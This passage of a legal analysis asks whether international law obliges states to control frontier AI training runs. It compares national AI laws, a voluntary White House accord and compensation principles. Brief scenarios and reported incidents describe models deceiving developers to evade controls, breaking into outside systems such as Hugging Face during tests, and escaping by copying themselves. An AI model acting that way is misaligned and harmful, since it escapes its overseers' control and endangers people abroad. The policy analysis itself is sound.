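| Notify and consult (Articles 8 and 9) | The rule stated in 2015, and many treaties | Probably, once an assessment confirms a significant risk |
| Warn of an emergency (Article 17) | Corfu Channel, and treaties on nuclear and other accidents | Yes, at least when the government knows of the danger |
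| Require prior authorization (Article 6) | Common national practice; implied by the duty to control private operators | Public control, probably; a particular permit system, no |
| Wait up to six months (Article 8) | Similar periods in some treaties | No |
| Inform the public (Article 13) | Environmental and human rights treaties; the Court found no duty to consult arising from Article 13 | Not through the Articles alone |
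| Accept a fact-finding commission (Article 19) | Some treaties | No, unless the state has agreed to it |

The six-month wait is the clearest example of a rule that binds only states that have agreed to it. The 1997 convention on shared rivers also sets six months, but China voted against it and the United States has never joined. Pemmaraju records that time limits were among the disputed issues during the drafting of the Articles. Customary law requires good faith, so a state could not approve a dangerous training run the day after giving notice. But it could probably set a 60-day wait if that gave other states a real chance to respond.

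Customary law does not require states to accept compulsory fact-finding either. According to Pemmaraju, many ILC members opposed any compulsory system for settling disputes, but they could agree on the fact-finding commission in Article 19. A state that has not accepted such a procedure has no customary duty to let foreign experts into a data centre.

Suppose the United States allowed a developer to begin a reinforcement learning run that could plausibly disable power stations in Canada, and no American authority had considered the risk. Canada's best complaint would be that the United States had not used due diligence to find and control the danger. Even if no harm had occurred, Canada could also complain that the United States had not assessed the risk, but it would have to persuade a court to extend the 2015 judgment beyond environmental risks. If an assessment had confirmed the danger,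 Canada could complain that the United States had not notified it. Canada would have no separate complaint that the United States waited less than six months for its response, supervised the developer without issuing a formal licence, or did not publish the assessment.

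## National frontier AI rules as evidence of state practice

The court decisions on the duty of prevention concerned pulp mills, seabed mining, a road and greenhouse gas emissions, so a government that wanted to show a customary rule specific to AI training would have to rely on how governments treat AI. Several governments have made rules for frontier developers since 2023, but a national rule counts towards custom only under certain conditions.

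### What would count as custom

Under the ILC's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), a customary rule requires both a general practice and its acceptance as law, and each needs its own evidence.

To be general, a practice must be widespread, representative and consistent (conclusion 8). Not every state has to take part, but those most involved in the activity, or most likely to be concerned with the rule, should. No minimum period applies, although custom cannot form instantly. Laws, executive orders and court decisions count as state practice. Companies' conduct counts only as far as governments endorse it or react to it.

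Acceptance as law (*opinio juris*) requires more than obeying domestic law or acting out of political convenience. Legislation is most useful as evidence when the legislature states that it is carrying out a duty under customary international law.

The best evidence of a rule for AI training would be a law requiring permission for frontier training runs, passed because the runs might injure people abroad and because the legislature thought international law required this control. Several such laws in the relevant countries would strongly support the existence of a rule.

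A state can also argue, more modestly, that the general duty of prevention covers physical harm from AI and therefore applies to a dangerous training run even if no country has an AI law. Paragraph 5 of the United Nations commentary to conclusion 2 allows lawyers to deduce a specific rule, with caution, from a general one that is already custom. The state needs national AI laws as evidence only for the more ambitious claim that states have already classified frontier training as hazardous.

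### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk (Articles 51 and 52).

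The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before the main pretraining run, so notice can be due around the time the run begins. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The systemic risks it must assess include those that come from developing the model.

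A developer does not need permission for any of this. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly postpones separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and keeps the 10^25 presumption.

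All these duties apply to training only if the company intends to offer the model in the EU, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act would probably not have applied to the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

The AI Act also differs from the Prevention Articles, which make the country where training takes place responsible for controlling the risk to other countries. The Act instead has the EU regulate models that reach its own market, wherever they were trained. If a French company trained a model in France and offered it only in Brazil, the Act's frontier duties would not apply, although France would be the state of origin under the Articles.

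### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have started a training run intended to use that many. All of them must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

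Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to fit this exception, which is doubtful.

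New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to comply with it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours and file a statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The amended act omits the original bill's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

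Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a means of full shutdown before training a covered model, but even that bill did not require the government's permission. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The ILC gave a similar reason for not listing hazardous activities.

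Congress could still override both laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft targets laws on AI development, so it would affect the rules that come closest to regulating training. The September Senate draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported. Congress had passed neither draft by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

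### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold, which a decree sets at 10^26 operations. The decree adds other conditions, including that the system could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

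The phrase "throughout the system's life" could include training, but the act does not require developers to get approval before starting a training run. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

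### China's filing and security assessment rules

China's main rules for these models are its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file information about its algorithm with the authorities (Article 17). In practice, a developer cannot offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until the internet regulator has accepted its filing, so China's system is the only one of these that works much like a licence.

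The filing, however, is a licence to release a model, not to train one. The measures exclude organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China (Article 2). The assessment also mostly concerns the model's output. The national standard behind it lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A developer could train a model that is very good at cyberattacks and use it internally without having to file.

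Since January 2026, China's amended Cybersecurity Law has also committed the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The provision states a general policy and does not require a permit for training.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law on frontier training. Instead, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

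1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates at first, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

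Of these measures, the accord refers to training most directly, but it creates no legal duty. A company that missed the December deadline would break its promise to the president without violating any regulation.

### The six measures compared

| Measure | Trigger | Stage | What the developer must do | Harm abroad considered? | Duty to tell other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notice possible before or during training; other duties only for models meant for the EU market | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Not expressly; risks "at Union level" | None outside the EU |
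| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | From the start of training, through internal use and release | Publish a framework and model reports; notify the state of risks and incidents | The definition of catastrophic risk has no territorial limit | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Publish a framework, file a statement, report incidents | Broadly as in California | None |
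| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations and further conditions | Throughout the system's life | Assess and reduce risks, submit the results | Not expressly | None |
| China's interim measures | A public service that could influence opinion | Before public release | Pass a security assessment and file; permission in practice | No | None |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signature by the company | Training and deployment | Set up internal controls and hire an auditor | Not expressly, though it covers hacking of outside systems | None |

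### Disclosure more than permission

None of these measures makes a developer obtain a government's permission before training, which is what Article 6 requires. China requires something close to permission, but for an activity other than training. The other measures mostly require developers to assess risks themselves and report or publish the results.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report their plans for training any model using more than 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and test results. The companies did not have to wait for approval. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's database entry, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists it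 as defunct.

The revocation is significant evidence against a customary rule. According to paragraph 6 of the United Nations commentary to conclusion 9, a practice does not create custom if states consider themselves free to follow or drop it. The country with the most frontier developers adopted early notice and dropped it 15 months later, without suggesting that it owed notice to anyone abroad.

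The measures are also not yet widespread. The EU's 27 members, China, South Korea and the United States make up 30 countries, or about 16% of the UN's membership. The small number is less of a problem because few countries have a frontier developer to regulate, and the 30 include both of the main states of origin. But the countries "most likely to be concerned" with a rule on transboundary harm also include those exposed to the harm. In the United Nations commentary's example of foreign investment, both the countries that send capital and those that receive it have to be considered. Nearly every country is exposed to possible harm from AI, and most of them have no rule on training.

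The national rules are also inconsistent. In the Fisheries case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat a ten-mile limit for bays as custom because some states used it and others used different limits. The compute thresholds for AI differ tenfold, and China's measures have none. Different numbers would not prevent a general rule if the countries agreed on its substance, but the rules have in common only that some developers of powerful models must assess some risks and give an authority some information about them.

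### Whose safety the laws protect

The stated purposes of these laws are mostly domestic. The EU's AI Act aims to improve the internal market and protect health, safety and fundamental rights in the Union. South Korea's act refers to the rights and dignity of its people and to national competitiveness. China's measures refer to national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organizations. None of them presents its rules on frontier models as fulfilling a duty to other countries.

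California's law is a partial exception. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition does not specify where the victims must be, so a developer that considered only Americans would not comply. But the legislature could have covered foreign victims without believing that international law required it to. The law allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government but has no procedure for warning a foreign government.

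Under Article 78, the EU "may" exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to protect it. This allows useful cooperation but does not create a duty to notify.

The accord is especially weak evidence of *opinio juris*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The test for custom excludes moral commitment as a motive, and in any case the commitment was between companies and their own government.

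### The argument that states already regard these runs as dangerous

Those who believe a customary rule is forming can argue that compute thresholds are not arbitrary, and that governments do not usually regulate harmless work the way they regulate frontier AI. The EU, South Korea and California all place the largest models in a separate class. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes events such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. California's duties begin when training starts, and the EU requires early notice.

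In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They also described many AI risks as inherently international. The signatories included the United States, China and countries without frontier developers, such as Kenya.

National AI laws may count as evidence of state practice even if their purpose is domestic. Most countries license chemical works and nuclear plants mainly to protect their own people. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice treated environmental impact assessment as a requirement of general international law without asking why each country had adopted it. By the same reasoning, a court could one day cite dozens of AI laws that require risk assessment as evidence that the practice is custom.

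This comparison works better as a prediction than as a description of the law in 2026. By 2010, countries had been assessing environmental impacts for decades, and treaties such as the Espoo Convention applied the practice to cross-border harm. The oldest compute-threshold AI duties still in force date from August 2025, and no treaty requires an assessment of a training run's effects abroad. The Bletchley Declaration supports cooperation, but its signatories accepted no legal duty to authorize training or warn one another about it.

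National rules are good evidence that states know about the risk and that a properly informed observer would too. A government that has signed the declaration, or receives risk summaries under its own law, can hardly claim that nobody foresaw any danger. However, the rules are poor evidence that states feel legally bound to control the risk for each other's benefit.

### State laws in a federation

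International law treats a country's territorial units, such as California and New York, as part of that country, so SB 53 is United States practice. However, a central government's acts usually carry more weight than those of its territorial units, and conflicting practice within one country may carry less weight (conclusion 7).

State and federal practice in the United States conflict. California's SB 53 requires disclosure, while *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An American diplomat could reasonably tell a foreign government that SB 53 is California's policy and does not express the legal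 views of the United States.

A federal law that overrode the state laws could strengthen or weaken the evidence for custom. If Congress replaced them with a national duty to assess risks, American practice would become more consistent and carry more weight. If Congress removed them without replacing them, one of the two main states of origin would have no binding rule on frontier training.

### Company pledges

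Only the government's part in the accord counts as state practice, not the companies' conduct under it. By signing the accord and agreeing on deadlines with the companies, the White House has endorsed the view that developers should control and audit training. The accord is therefore some evidence of a general practice of oversight.

The accord equally supports the opposite conclusion, since the government chose not to make those controls compulsory. Basu describes the accord as formalizing industry self-regulation. The text leaves open the possibility of future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

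Earlier pledges show that such a start may not lead to lasting regulation. In September 2023 eight companies joined seven others in making safety commitments, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called "an important bridge to government action". Within weeks Biden issued the executive order that Trump later revoked. Three years after the first pledges, the federal government was again relying on voluntary ones.

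In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set level. A government that enforced this promise would come close to prevention in the Articles' sense, but so far it remains mainly a commitment by the companies themselves.

### Objections by the leading AI countries

A country that clearly and persistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming is not bound by it. The United States has laid some of the groundwork for such an objection. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The speech did not object to the duty of prevention, since a country can oppose a world AI regulator and still accept that it must not let its companies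 injure people abroad.

If the country with the most frontier training refused to treat training as legally hazardous, it would be hard to show a general practice, so that country might not need the exception for persistent objectors.

China's position is different but gives little more support to a rule that states must authorize training runs. It has called for more international cooperation on AI and proposed a world organization to promote it, but its binding rules mainly cover services offered to the public in China. China does not claim, in its proposals or its domestic rules, that international law requires this authorization.

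On the evidence up to December 2026, states have no general practice, accepted as law, of treating frontier training as hazardous to other countries. A formal protest could change this faster than another transparency law. If a model in training damaged a power station abroad, and the affected government protested that the state of origin had broken a legal duty, other governments would have to decide whether they agreed.

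### National standards in consultations under Article 10(f)

National rules have a second use that does not depend on custom. Under Article 10(f), states consulting about preventive measures are to consider the standards that the affected state applies "to the same or comparable activities" and those applied in comparable regional or international practice, without anyone having to prove that these standards legally bind the state of origin.

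If a developer planned a reinforcement learning run in Texas and the American government consulted France about the risk, France could cite the AI Act and ask for adversarial testing, protection of the model weights and prompt reporting of incidents. The United States could hardly call these requests unreasonable, because France applies the same standards to models on its own market, including those of the French developer Mistral.

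The factor also limits what France could ask for. If France demanded that the United States license the run, American officials could reply that France does not license Mistral's training. They could add that the AI Act would not cover the Texas model unless the developer meant to offer it in Europe. France could still ask for a licence on other grounds, but its own practice would weaken its case.

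China would be in a similar position. It could cite its security assessment if the consultation concerned a public chatbot. But a training run for internal use is not a comparable activity under its measures, so China would have no domestic standard to cite for one.

Under paragraph 13 of the commentary to Article 10, the factor is particularly relevant where the states concerned have no standard of their own. Kenya could therefore cite European practice in a consultation with the United States. It could probably also cite the accord as evidence that outside audits are practical. No affected state applies the accord as a standard, but it may count as comparable practice.

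### National standards in judging due diligence

A court deciding whether a government had used due diligence would also look at what other governments do. Under the commentary to Article 3, states must adopt legislation that incorporates accepted international standards, and those standards are a necessary reference point for judging whether a state's measures are suitable (paragraph 4).

National AI rules are most useful as evidence of what governments can feasibly do. Suppose that in 2027 an unreleased model in an American data centre disables a hospital in Canada, and that no federal agency knew about the training run. The United States could hardly argue that finding out about it was impractical, because the EU receives notice of large models, California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, and the White House itself has set deadlines for auditors.

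California's information could also hurt the American defence. International law treats California's agencies as part of the United States, so a court might decide that the United States knew whatever the state's Office of Emergency Services knew. This is an inference from the general rules on responsibility, which no court has applied to AI reports. If it is right, the federal government has a reason to make sure that warnings sent to California also reach a federal agency.

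The accord would be a weak defence by itself, because a state must set suitable rules for private operators and apply them. A government that accepts a promise to hire an auditor, without a date for the audit or a penalty for ignoring it, has only partly met this duty. The accord would be a stronger defence if officials read the auditors' findings and had the power to act on them.

Due diligence can require more than common practice, as the Alabama case showed, and the ILC expected much stricter standards for ultra-hazardous activities. Even if every country let dangerous training runs begin without review, a court could still find that a good government would have reviewed them. The court would need other evidence of the danger, however, because national laws would no longer help the complaining state.

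The standard is less demanding for poorer countries, so one hosting a foreign company's data centre would not need its own version of the EU's AI Office. It could start by requiring the company to hand over the documents it already prepares for the EU and California, which would cost the country very little.

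## What changes if training is covered, and which duties remain if it is not

If the Prevention Articles cover frontier training, a state can complain about another government's supervision of a training run before the run has injured anyone. Governments could also use the Articles as a guide when writing their own rules for training. The Articles would not settle who compensates the victims if a model causes harm abroad. If the Articles do not cover training, an affected state has to rely on more general duties, which are much less specific about what a government must do and when.

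### Breach without harm

Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a government meets it by assessing a training run carefully, setting sensible conditions and enforcing them, even if the model later disables a foreign hospital. It may be in breach if it takes none of these steps, even if no harm results.

The duties to assess and to authorize are the clearest examples of duties a state can breach before any harm occurs. Both must be carried out before the activity begins, so a state breaches them when a hazardous run starts without an assessment or permission. It is harder to establish an early breach of the general duty to prevent harm, because the ILC's separate 2001 articles on state responsibility provide that a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice applied that rule to the prevention of genocide in 2007. A state accused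 of general carelessness could therefore argue that it has breached nothing until someone suffers harm. An affected state would do better to complain about a missing assessment, which was enough for the Court to find against Costa Rica in 2015.

A state in breach must end the breach and repair any injury it has caused, which may include paying compensation. If there has been no harm, it would have to carry out the missing assessment and decide again whether the run may continue. Governments do not always press claims for compensation. In 1986 a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland washed toxic chemicals into the Rhine. The International Law Commission recorded that the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry, but the neighbouring states left compensation to the company.

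Other states could demand that the state of origin assess and authorize the run, but not that it end the run permanently, because a breach neither makes the training unlawful nor gives them a veto. If the state of origin refused, an affected state could take countermeasures, such as suspending a duty it owes that state under another agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate and aim to bring the state of origin back into compliance, not to punish it.

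A dispute over a training run would be hard to bring before the International Court of Justice, because both states must consent to the Court's jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in 1986, and China has no general acceptance in force. A state complaining about a training run in either country would need that government's agreement or a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute.

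### The burden of proof

Neither the Articles nor the commentary places the legal burden of proving that it complied on the state of origin, even though that state has most of the evidence about its own supervision. A footnote to paragraph 6 of the commentary to Article 1 mentions only that different burdens apply to state responsibility and to liability. Druzin and colleagues think it would be logical to make AI developers prove that their products are safe, but accept that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. They also cite the Pulp Mills judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay.

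The state of origin would still have the heavier burden in practice. If Canada showed that a dangerous run took place in Texas and that no American agency had any public record of reviewing it, the United States could answer convincingly only by producing an assessment, the conditions it set and its inspection reports. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court allowed a state to rely more on circumstantial evidence when another state's exclusive control of its territory made direct proof impossible. If the United States withheld all its records as secret, the Court might draw its own conclusions from the evidence it had.

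### Who pays when prevention fails

The Articles do not cover compensation for harm that occurs even though the government did everything required of it. An earlier draft, published by the United Nations, included the principle that victims should not have to bear the entire loss. The ILC returned to the subject in 2006 with eight principles on the allocation of loss. Their two purposes are "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims and the protection and restoration of the environment, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006).

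The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) assumes that the state of origin has already met its duties of prevention. It notes that harm can still happen, for example because the safety measures prove inadequate or because nobody could have identified the particular risk when the government authorized the activity. Both could easily happen in AI training, where a model may develop an ability that no test was designed to detect.

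Principle 4 asks the state of origin to arrange several sources of money:

1. The operator, or another suitable person or entity, is liable without the victim having to prove fault.
2. The operator keeps insurance, a bond or another financial guarantee to cover claims.
3. Where appropriate, the industry sets up a national fund.
4. If these are not enough, the state ensures that additional money is available.

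Suppose a model in training shuts down power stations abroad and causes $10 billion in damage that the principles cover. The developer's insurance pays $1 billion, the developer pays $4 billion before it runs out of money, and an industry fund pays $2 billion. The state of origin should then ensure that victims can obtain the remaining $3 billion. It need not pay all of this from its own budget, and could instead have required larger insurance policies or a larger fund beforehand.

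The principles do not bind states. The ILC deliberately wrote them as a declaration and did not try to establish which parts were already customary law. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) records that the ILC recommended that the Assembly endorse them, but the Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments. The idea that polluters should pay, which underlies the principles, is not firmly established either. A tribunal ruling in 2004 on a dispute between France and the Netherlands over the Rhine held that this idea was not part of general international law.

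### Applying the 2006 principles to an AI developer

The principles define the operator as "any person in command or control of the activity" when the incident occurs. During training, testing and internal use, this would normally be the developer. A company that only rents out the data centre would probably not qualify, because it does not direct the run. Once a business abroad runs its own copy of published weights, that business fits the definition better than the developer does.

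Liability would be harder to assign if a model escaped by copying itself to other computers and caused damage a week later, because it might no longer be under anyone's control. It would make sense to treat the escape as the incident, so that the developer remained liable, but the ILC did not consider this problem. A national law could avoid it by making the developer liable, since the principles allow states to choose someone other than the operator.

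The developer would be liable even if it had followed every condition in its permit. Victims would still have to show that the model caused their loss, which might require records that only the developer holds. They could bring their claims in the state of origin on the same terms as its residents. Under paragraph 3 of the commentary to Article 15 of the Prevention Articles, that state may not bar a claim on the ground that the injury would occur abroad.

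Compensation won in court can come too late to help. The ILC's commentary cites the litigation over the oil tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which took 13 years. A hospital that had lost its equipment could not wait that long, so the insurance or fund would need a way to pay undisputed costs before the final judgment.

The 2006 principles have the same scope as the Prevention Articles, so they would exclude most deliberate misuse of a model and losses from the theft of data or money alone. Victims could claim income lost because of an injury or property damage, such as the wages of a factory worker injured by a malfunctioning machine. If the Articles do not cover a training run, the principles do not cover it either, and victims have to rely on national law or another treaty.

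### Insurance and compensation funds for AI

Tran argues that AI governance has concentrated too much on preventing harm and too little on compensating people afterwards. Drawing on vaccine injury programmes, nuclear liability treaties, financial crises and environmental law, Tran identifies ideas that might work across borders, including liability without fault, shared funds and "liability channelling", which directs claims to one designated party. For example, if a company in Southeast Asia built a medical chatbot on an American developer's published model and the chatbot gave dangerous advice, patients would know whom to sue under channelling, but the other company could have less incentive to be careful.

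Such a chatbot would probably fall outside the 2006 principles because patients act on its advice. But Tran's subject is wider than physical harm, and includes the case of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. A compensation system for AI might reasonably cover such injuries, but it would need a different legal basis from the ILC's principles.

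Private insurance works best where insurers can identify the victims and estimate the losses. Tran reports that insurers are already testing policies for losses from chatbot errors. Attacks on critical infrastructure, by contrast, have complex effects and require governments to respond quickly. No insurer has a long record of accidents from which to calculate a premium for a model that might disable several countries' power grids. For nuclear accidents, governments sometimes act as insurers of last resort once private cover runs out.

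Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for AI companies. The case for public support is clearer for vaccines, because vaccination also protects people who do not receive it. A government could answer this objection by charging developers for the guarantee, and charging more for riskier training runs. It would have to estimate the risk, but even a somewhat inaccurate charge would be better than publicly insuring a private company for free.

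A compensation fund would also require cooperation between countries that are competing to develop AI. Tran treats this competition as a major obstacle and does not propose a specific international institution. The domestic parts of Principle 4 would be easier to introduce, because the United States or China could require its own developers to carry insurance without waiting for the other. Neither a fund nor insurance could restore lives lost in a disaster or compensate anyone for human extinction. The ILC gave a similar reason for preferring prevention to compensation.

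### Why the reason for exclusion matters

If training is not covered, the duties that remain depend on the reason. If only later use of the model counts as the hazardous activity, the Articles still apply to that use, and the government just has to act later. If the risk from a training run is too small, most other rules will not require much either, because they also depend on foreseeable danger. Those other rules matter most if a run is dangerous but a court decides that harm through software does not meet the Articles' requirement of physical consequences.

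### The general no-harm rule

A court could find that Article 1 does not cover training and still hold that the state of origin had a duty to prevent the harm, because Article 18 preserves states' other obligations under treaties and customary international law.

The general no-harm rule is older and broader than the Articles. The International Law Commission traced Article 3 to the maxim that people should use their property without injuring that of others. The general rule protects other states' rights in general, as the Corfu Channel case shows. If a model disabled a foreign hospital and patients died, an affected state could therefore base its claim on the deaths, without having to show that a network command had a "physical quality".

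This breadth also makes the no-harm rule less certain. Almost any government policy can hurt someone abroad, and courts have not explained which non-physical harms a state must prevent. A state harmed by a collapse in share prices would have a weak claim under this rule too. The rule is most useful where people die or equipment fails and the only dispute is whether software counts as a physical cause.

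It also gives the state of origin more discretion over procedure, because it does not require a licence or a waiting period, and courts have required a formal assessment only for environmental risks.

### Due diligence in cyberspace

Some states accept a more specific duty not to let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said that due diligence binds states in cyberspace. The 55-member African Union took the same position in 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have said that they do not see enough state practice to establish such a rule.

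The disagreement stems partly from a voluntary norm that UN experts agreed on in 2015. The United Kingdom has argued that states would not have called the norm voluntary if they already thought it was binding. Supporters reply that the no-harm rule applies to all activity on a state's territory, so it does not need a separate version for computers. Their argument is stronger for the basic duty to stop a known attack than for detailed prevention rules, which would need separate evidence.

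The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by independent legal experts, describes what a binding duty might look like. A state would have to take feasible measures against operations from its territory that violate another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences. The harm need not be physical, so the duty could cover some large thefts of data that the Prevention Articles probably do not cover. But "serious" is a higher threshold than the Articles' "significant", and most of the experts did not think states had to monitor their networks or take general preventive measures.

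For a training run, this duty would usually begin too late. Suppose a model breaks out of a data centre in Texas and starts attacking power companies in France. Once American officials know about the attack, they would have to take reasonable steps to stop it, perhaps by ordering the developer to shut down the model. The duty would not have required them to examine the run before it started. If nobody had ordered the attack, there would also be a dispute over whether a model acting by itself could violate France's rights. France could avoid that dispute by relying on the general no-harm rule. But the United States does not accept that the cyber duty is binding, and it presumably does not accept that a broader rule would impose the same duty.

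### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many experts think that people could lose control of advanced AI. The probability is uncertain, but it is not zero and the harm would be irreversible.
2. The precautionary principle applies to such risks because it has spread from environmental law to public health and potentially dangerous technologies.
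3. Precaution can require a state to act, not merely permit it to do so, because courts have linked it to due diligence.
4. Under the right to life, states must protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
5. States must therefore assess the danger and regulate AI development. The authors cite European human rights cases that call for rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities.

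This argument does not depend on Article 1's requirement of physical consequences. It would also cover some dangers that the Articles probably exclude, such as a person using a model's advice to make a pathogen. A government must protect people from foreseeable criminal violence as well as accidents.

The weakest premise is that precaution is a general principle that binds states outside environmental law. The paper acknowledges that scholars disagree about this. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. The examples from food safety and chemicals show that states can agree to take precautions against particular dangers, but not that they have accepted the same duty for every technology.

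Their best reply is that the right to life can support much of the conclusion without a separate principle of precaution. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interprets that right in its General Comment No. 36 as requiring states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a waste site and a reservoir. In some cases it has required a "real and immediate risk", but it developed this test mainly for police protection of particular people, so the test is less suitable for a danger to the whole population.

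The reply works better for known AI risks than for speculative ones. In the waste-site case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, experts had warned the authorities about methane before an explosion killed 39 people. The break-ins during AI tests in 2026 gave governments a comparable warning about models attacking outside systems, but not about extinction. Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years in the future. The Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could make the same argument about a distant AI risk, but it would be less convincing if the danger could arrive suddenly.

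It is also uncertain whether a state owes this duty to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted such a duty for environmental damage that begins on a state's territory. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in this way for climate change. The United States is a party to the UN treaty but rejects applying it broadly outside its own territory, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. One reply is that the right to life is also customary law, but customary law may not include every duty that human rights bodies have found in the treaties.

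The territorial problem matters less when the danger is worldwide. If an American training run could kill people everywhere, the American government would have to protect its own residents, and measures that made the run safer would also protect foreigners. But those measures would not give foreign governments a right to see the assessment or comment on it.

### The four routes compared

The table compares what each route would require if a court accepted that it applied to frontier training.

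| Route | What triggers the duty | Permission before training | Notice to other states | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention Articles | A risk of significant harm through physical consequences | Required, based on an assessment | Before the decision, with a wait of up to six months | Whether training is covered; some duties are not custom |
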